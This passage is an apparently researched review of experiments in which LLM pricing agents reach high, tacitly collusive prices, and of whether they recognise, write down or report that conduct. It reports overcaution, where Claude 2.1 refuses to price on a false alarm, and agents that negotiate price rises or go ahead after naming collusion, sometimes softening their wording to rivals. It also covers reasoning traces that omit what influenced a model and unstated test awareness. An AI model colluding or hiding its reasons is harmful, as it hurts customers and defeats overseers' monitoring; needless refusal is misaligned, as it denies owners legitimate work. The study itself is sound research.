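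Prices can also stay high with little punishment when the firms run on different models. Lee tested 11 combinations of Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and GPT models in four-firm markets, with 20 runs of each. Gemini firms always opened at 3.00 and Claude firms at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. Prices usually fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude mostly stopped changing theirs. In the early rounds, both models responded to about half of all new undercuts by cutting their own price, but after round 30 Gemini did so 22 per cent of the time and Claude 18 per cent.

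The average collusiveness index varied with the mix of models. It was 0.73 in markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, compared with 0.24 for DeepSeek alone. With one firm per model, it was 0.02. These comparisons are tentative because none of the seven mixing effects remains significant on Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons.

A DeepSeek agent that shared a market with Gemini could truthfully write that it was undercutting its competitors, even though every firm charged far more than the Nash price of 1.33. In these markets, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The six-cent difference shifted profit from each Gemini firm to each DeepSeek firm, equal to about a quarter of the gap between Nash and monopoly profit, and Gemini rarely retaliated. Lee compares this to price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price and others follow just below it.

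Lee calls these outcomes collusion because of the firms' profits. Under Tran and Yu's standard, the label requires evidence that undercutting would be unprofitable, and the low rate of retaliation suggests that it would be profitable. But Lee did not force any price cuts, and some of the undercuts may have been only a cent. At the monopoly price, a one-cent undercut reduces each rival's sales by less than 1 per cent, which gives them little reason to start a price war. The agents might still have responded to a larger cut.

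The choice of label affects the remedy. If agents charge too much because they misread the market, better information or a different prompt may be enough. An enforced cartel will survive such changes as long as undercutting is unprofitable. But customers pay the same in both cases, which is an argument for a broader definition. The law paper *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) defines collusion as "covert or coordinated cooperation" at the expense of competitors, consumers or society, and does not require punishment. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* makes the related argument that enforcement against tacit collusion among people targets "conduct, not cognition".

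That paper also found that agents set up to value future profit charged supracompetitive prices, while agents that valued only current profit priced competitively, as the theory of tacit collusion predicts. In Tran and Yu's experiments, GPT-5.2's high prices also depended on its valuing future profit. When they told it that only current profit counted, its average price fell to almost exactly the Nash level, and the share of its responses that mentioned price wars or retaliation fell from 46 to 2 per cent.

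The evidence that GPT-4 punished price cuts now looks weaker. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4's price tended to follow the competitor's last price, with a coefficient of 0.103 under the profit prompt. Tran and Yu told gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to ignore future profit, which removed any reason to punish price cuts. The same regression still gave a larger coefficient, 0.21. They did not test GPT-4 itself, and their own test could miss a strategy that punishes only large or repeated cuts.

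An agent may not name collusion because it is not colluding. The clearest example comes from a second market, in which Tran and Yu had models trade an asset whose value the models privately knew. The traders earned no more than they would have in competition, and did not punish each other unless instructed to. Consistent with this behaviour, the researchers found essentially no talk of cooperation or punishment in the 382,700 notes and reasoning traces from traders without such instructions.

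The absence of wrongdoing can explain why some price-only agents did not mention collusion, but not why the chat-auction sellers didn't. Lee's Claude and Gemini agents could not communicate, yet "collude" or "collusion" appeared in more than a fifth of their notes. The term would have described the chat-auction sellers much better, but it never appears in their printed messages.

### Knowing the word without applying it

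An agent may be able to define a cartel without noticing that its own pricing resembles one. It would then answer a direct question about collusion correctly but not mention collusion while setting prices. This explanation fits GPT-4, which answered correctly when asked through ChatGPT, and the GPT-4.1 auction seller that wrote about collusion after its prompt had raised the subject.

Agents that can send messages sometimes use the word "collusion" only for the option they reject. The Gemini firms studied by Neves and Bussmann rejected "direct price collusion" and then negotiated price increases. Claude Opus 5 also reportedly proposed price floors after recognising that price-fixing could be illegal. These agents seem to have counted only one blunt tactic as collusion, and not other agreements with the same effect.

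Some agents use the vocabulary of coordination without understanding their market. In 4 of Lee's 20 all-Gemini markets, prices stayed at 3.00, where each firm earned less than half the Nash profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had an incentive to leave. Under the demand formula, a firm that cut its price to 2.00 would have earned about 14 times as much in that round.

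A poor grasp of the market may also explain why the small DeepSeek-based model charged 1.90 after researchers told it not to collude. In another test in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, the same model had to maximise profit in a symbolic maths problem. It charged 2.83, far above the two-firm monopoly price of 1.92, and earned less than the Nash profit. A model that cannot work out which prices are profitable will probably also struggle to recognise collusive ones.

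Other agents, including Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, did apply the label to themselves, and DeepSeek agents in Lee's markets applied it even to competitive prices.

### Recognition that stays out of the text

An agent might recognise collusion but not mention it in its written reasoning. This is hard to detect from the reasoning alone, because an agent that noticed nothing could write the same text. To test for it, researchers need cases in which they know what influenced the model.

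In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues put hints to the answer in the prompt and checked whether models that used the hints acknowledged them in their reasoning. According to Lee and Park's summary, the models did so less than 20 per cent of the time. A consideration can therefore change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning trace.

*Lie to Me* (2026), a follow-up to this work, compares the reasoning trace with the visible answer. The table shows how often three models acknowledged a hint in each.

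| Model | In the reasoning trace | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

The gap was particularly large for these models and may be smaller for others in the study. The missing acknowledgements also may not be deliberate, since a model answering a question has no obvious reason to list everything that influenced it.

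The plans and insights in pricing experiments are more like these answers than reasoning traces. Outside researchers can often read only this kind of text from OpenAI's recent models. Tran and Yu, for example, could classify only the visible notes of the GPT-5.4 models because OpenAI hides the models' reasoning.

Whether a model acknowledges an influence also seems to depend on the type of influence. In *Lie to Me*, models from every family were more likely to acknowledge hints that involved breaking rules than hints that put social pressure on them. Price-fixing also breaks a rule, so models may be relatively willing to mention it, although a hint in a test question is very different from a cartel.

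Some vending-machine agents did choose what to reveal. Fable 5 considered using a milder term for the conduct when writing to a rival, and Opus 4.8 emailed a rival without using the word "collusion", but both named the conduct in their private reasoning. These cases are evidence that agents leave their recognition of collusion out of messages, but weaker evidence that they leave it out of their reasoning traces.

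A plan can also leave out the condition that determines whether the agent follows it. In one GPT-5.2 market, Tran and Yu found that an agent with a long-run goal matched the whole of a forced price cut. They restarted the market with the same price history and plans, including a rule to match price cuts, but changed the goal to current profit. The agent then matched only about 40 per cent of the cut, roughly what an ordinary competitive seller would do. A reader who saw only the plan would have expected the same response both times.

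A similar comparison could test whether agents act on legal concerns they don't write down. Researchers could add a sentence about antitrust law to the prompt, find runs in which prices then fell, and check whether the traces mention the law. If they did not, the agent would have left out an influence on its prices. GPT-5.4 would be a good candidate because its prices fell to the Nash level when its prompt banned collusion.

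### Short notes with no place for a concern

Many of the experiments ask for little more than a price and a few short notes, but Lee's results indicate that this format is not what keeps agents from naming collusion. DeepSeek mentioned collusion in about a third of its notes and GPT-5-nano almost never did, although all the agents had the same 40-word limits and their average replies ranged only from 73 to 112 tokens.

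Forty words are enough to identify tacit collusion, so the differences must come mainly from the models. More space does not guarantee recognition. Lee and Park asked models for step-by-step reasoning and still reported that the models did not flag harmful behaviour, although they did not measure this.

The stated purpose of the text may matter more than its length. GPT-4's plans file was for pricing tests, and under the chat-auction prompt, another system handled risk checks, so those agents had reason to leave out legal concerns regardless of space.

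The reply format better explains the lack of warnings to users, because most of the required replies had no field for a warning. Agents could still have refused to answer in the required form, but only 64 of 176,000 replies in Lee's experiment were unreadable.

Giving an agent a way to report problems is not enough on its own to make it name collusion. The vending-machine agents had ways to report a rival, but no report of price-fixing appears in the published accounts. Claude 2.1, by contrast, objected to setting prices even though its form had no field for objections.

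### Treating the market as a game

An agent that believes it is playing a game should be less concerned about antitrust, because it sees no real customers to harm or laws to break. It might still mention collusion, since "tacit collusion" is a standard term in the economics of repeated games, and a model that recognises a textbook pricing game might use the term as a student would in an exam.

Agents that think they are in a game might write about collusion as an economic term without mentioning the law. Lee's prompt contained the sentence "The game lasts an unknown number of rounds", and three of the four models wrote about collusion often. In the experiment by Neves and Bussmann, one Gemini firm asked the other about "tacit collusion in this game", and the printed messages contain the economic term repeatedly but no mention of the law. Thinking they were in a game cannot be the whole explanation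 for what agents wrote, because GPT-5-nano read the same reference to a game in Lee's prompt and almost never wrote about collusion.

Agents may also have such a belief without writing it down. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied how models exploit loopholes in their tasks, searched for text in which models suggested that they might be in a test. Frontier models wrote this extremely rarely, but the researchers think it likely that models are sometimes aware of a test without revealing it. A pricing agent could similarly assume that its market is artificial and ignore the law for that reason, without mentioning the assumption or the law.

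Agents that write about being in a simulation do not always use it to excuse their conduct. Some vending-machine agents still raised concerns about penalties or ethics inside the simulation. To isolate the effect of believing that a market is simulated, researchers could run the same market twice, describing it once as a classroom game and once as a real shop, and compare what the agents write.

### What flagging requires

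A company that relies on its pricing agent to report harmful conduct needs the agent to classify its own conduct as harmful, write this down where someone will see it, and then warn its owner or stop. The table shows which of these steps different agents failed to complete.

| Agent | Classifies its conduct | Writes it down | Acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prices only | No sign of this in the printed plans | No | No |
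| DeepSeek in Lee's markets | Calls it tacit collusion, even at competitive prices | Yes, in its own notes | No |
| Gemini duopoly with messages | Partly; rejects "direct" collusion but negotiates price rises | Yes, to its rival | No; looks for a milder form |
| Chat-auction sellers | Unknown, since their private reasoning is unpublished | Not in the printed messages | No sign of this |
| Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Often correctly | Yes, in private reasoning | Sometimes refuse, sometimes go ahead |
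| Opus 5.5 | Considers collusion about thirty times | Yes | Rejects it each time |
| Claude 2.1, single seller | Wrongly, since it has no competitor | Yes | Refuses |

Deciding whether a high price is collusive is the hardest step for agents that see only prices. The answer may depend on how rivals would respond to a price cut that nobody has made. Tran and Yu could force a cut in a copy of the market, but an agent inside the market would have to cut its own price and risk starting a price war. Even then, it might not be able to tell whether rivals were punishing it or competing normally, and economists might disagree about whether to call the pricing tacit collusion.

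An agent that receives a price proposal from a competitor has much better evidence. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 could recognise what such a proposal meant, but sometimes went ahead anyway. They did not warn the company, even when they refused, but a person who read their reasoning could have stepped in.

There is also a good case against asking agents to flag more. Claude 2.1's false alarm left a seller without a price and prevented no collusion. An equally cautious agent might object when a shop matches a competitor's discount or raises prices to cover higher costs. Both are normally lawful, and an agent that blocked them would be of little use to a business.

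Frequent warnings would also become easy to ignore. Suppose an agent set a price every hour and warned its owner as often as Lee's DeepSeek agents wrote about collusion. The owner would receive about eight warnings a day, many of them about competitive prices. After a few weeks, the owner might well dismiss a warning about a real cartel.

A narrower rule would require the agent to report any message in which a competitor proposes or accepts a price, and any such message it is about to send. Under this rule, the auction sellers and several of the vending-machine agents would have had to report their messages. The rule would not catch high prices that arise without communication, so agents in the price-only duopolies would have had nothing to report. To find such prices, a company or regulator would have to examine the prices and test how the agents respond to a price cut.
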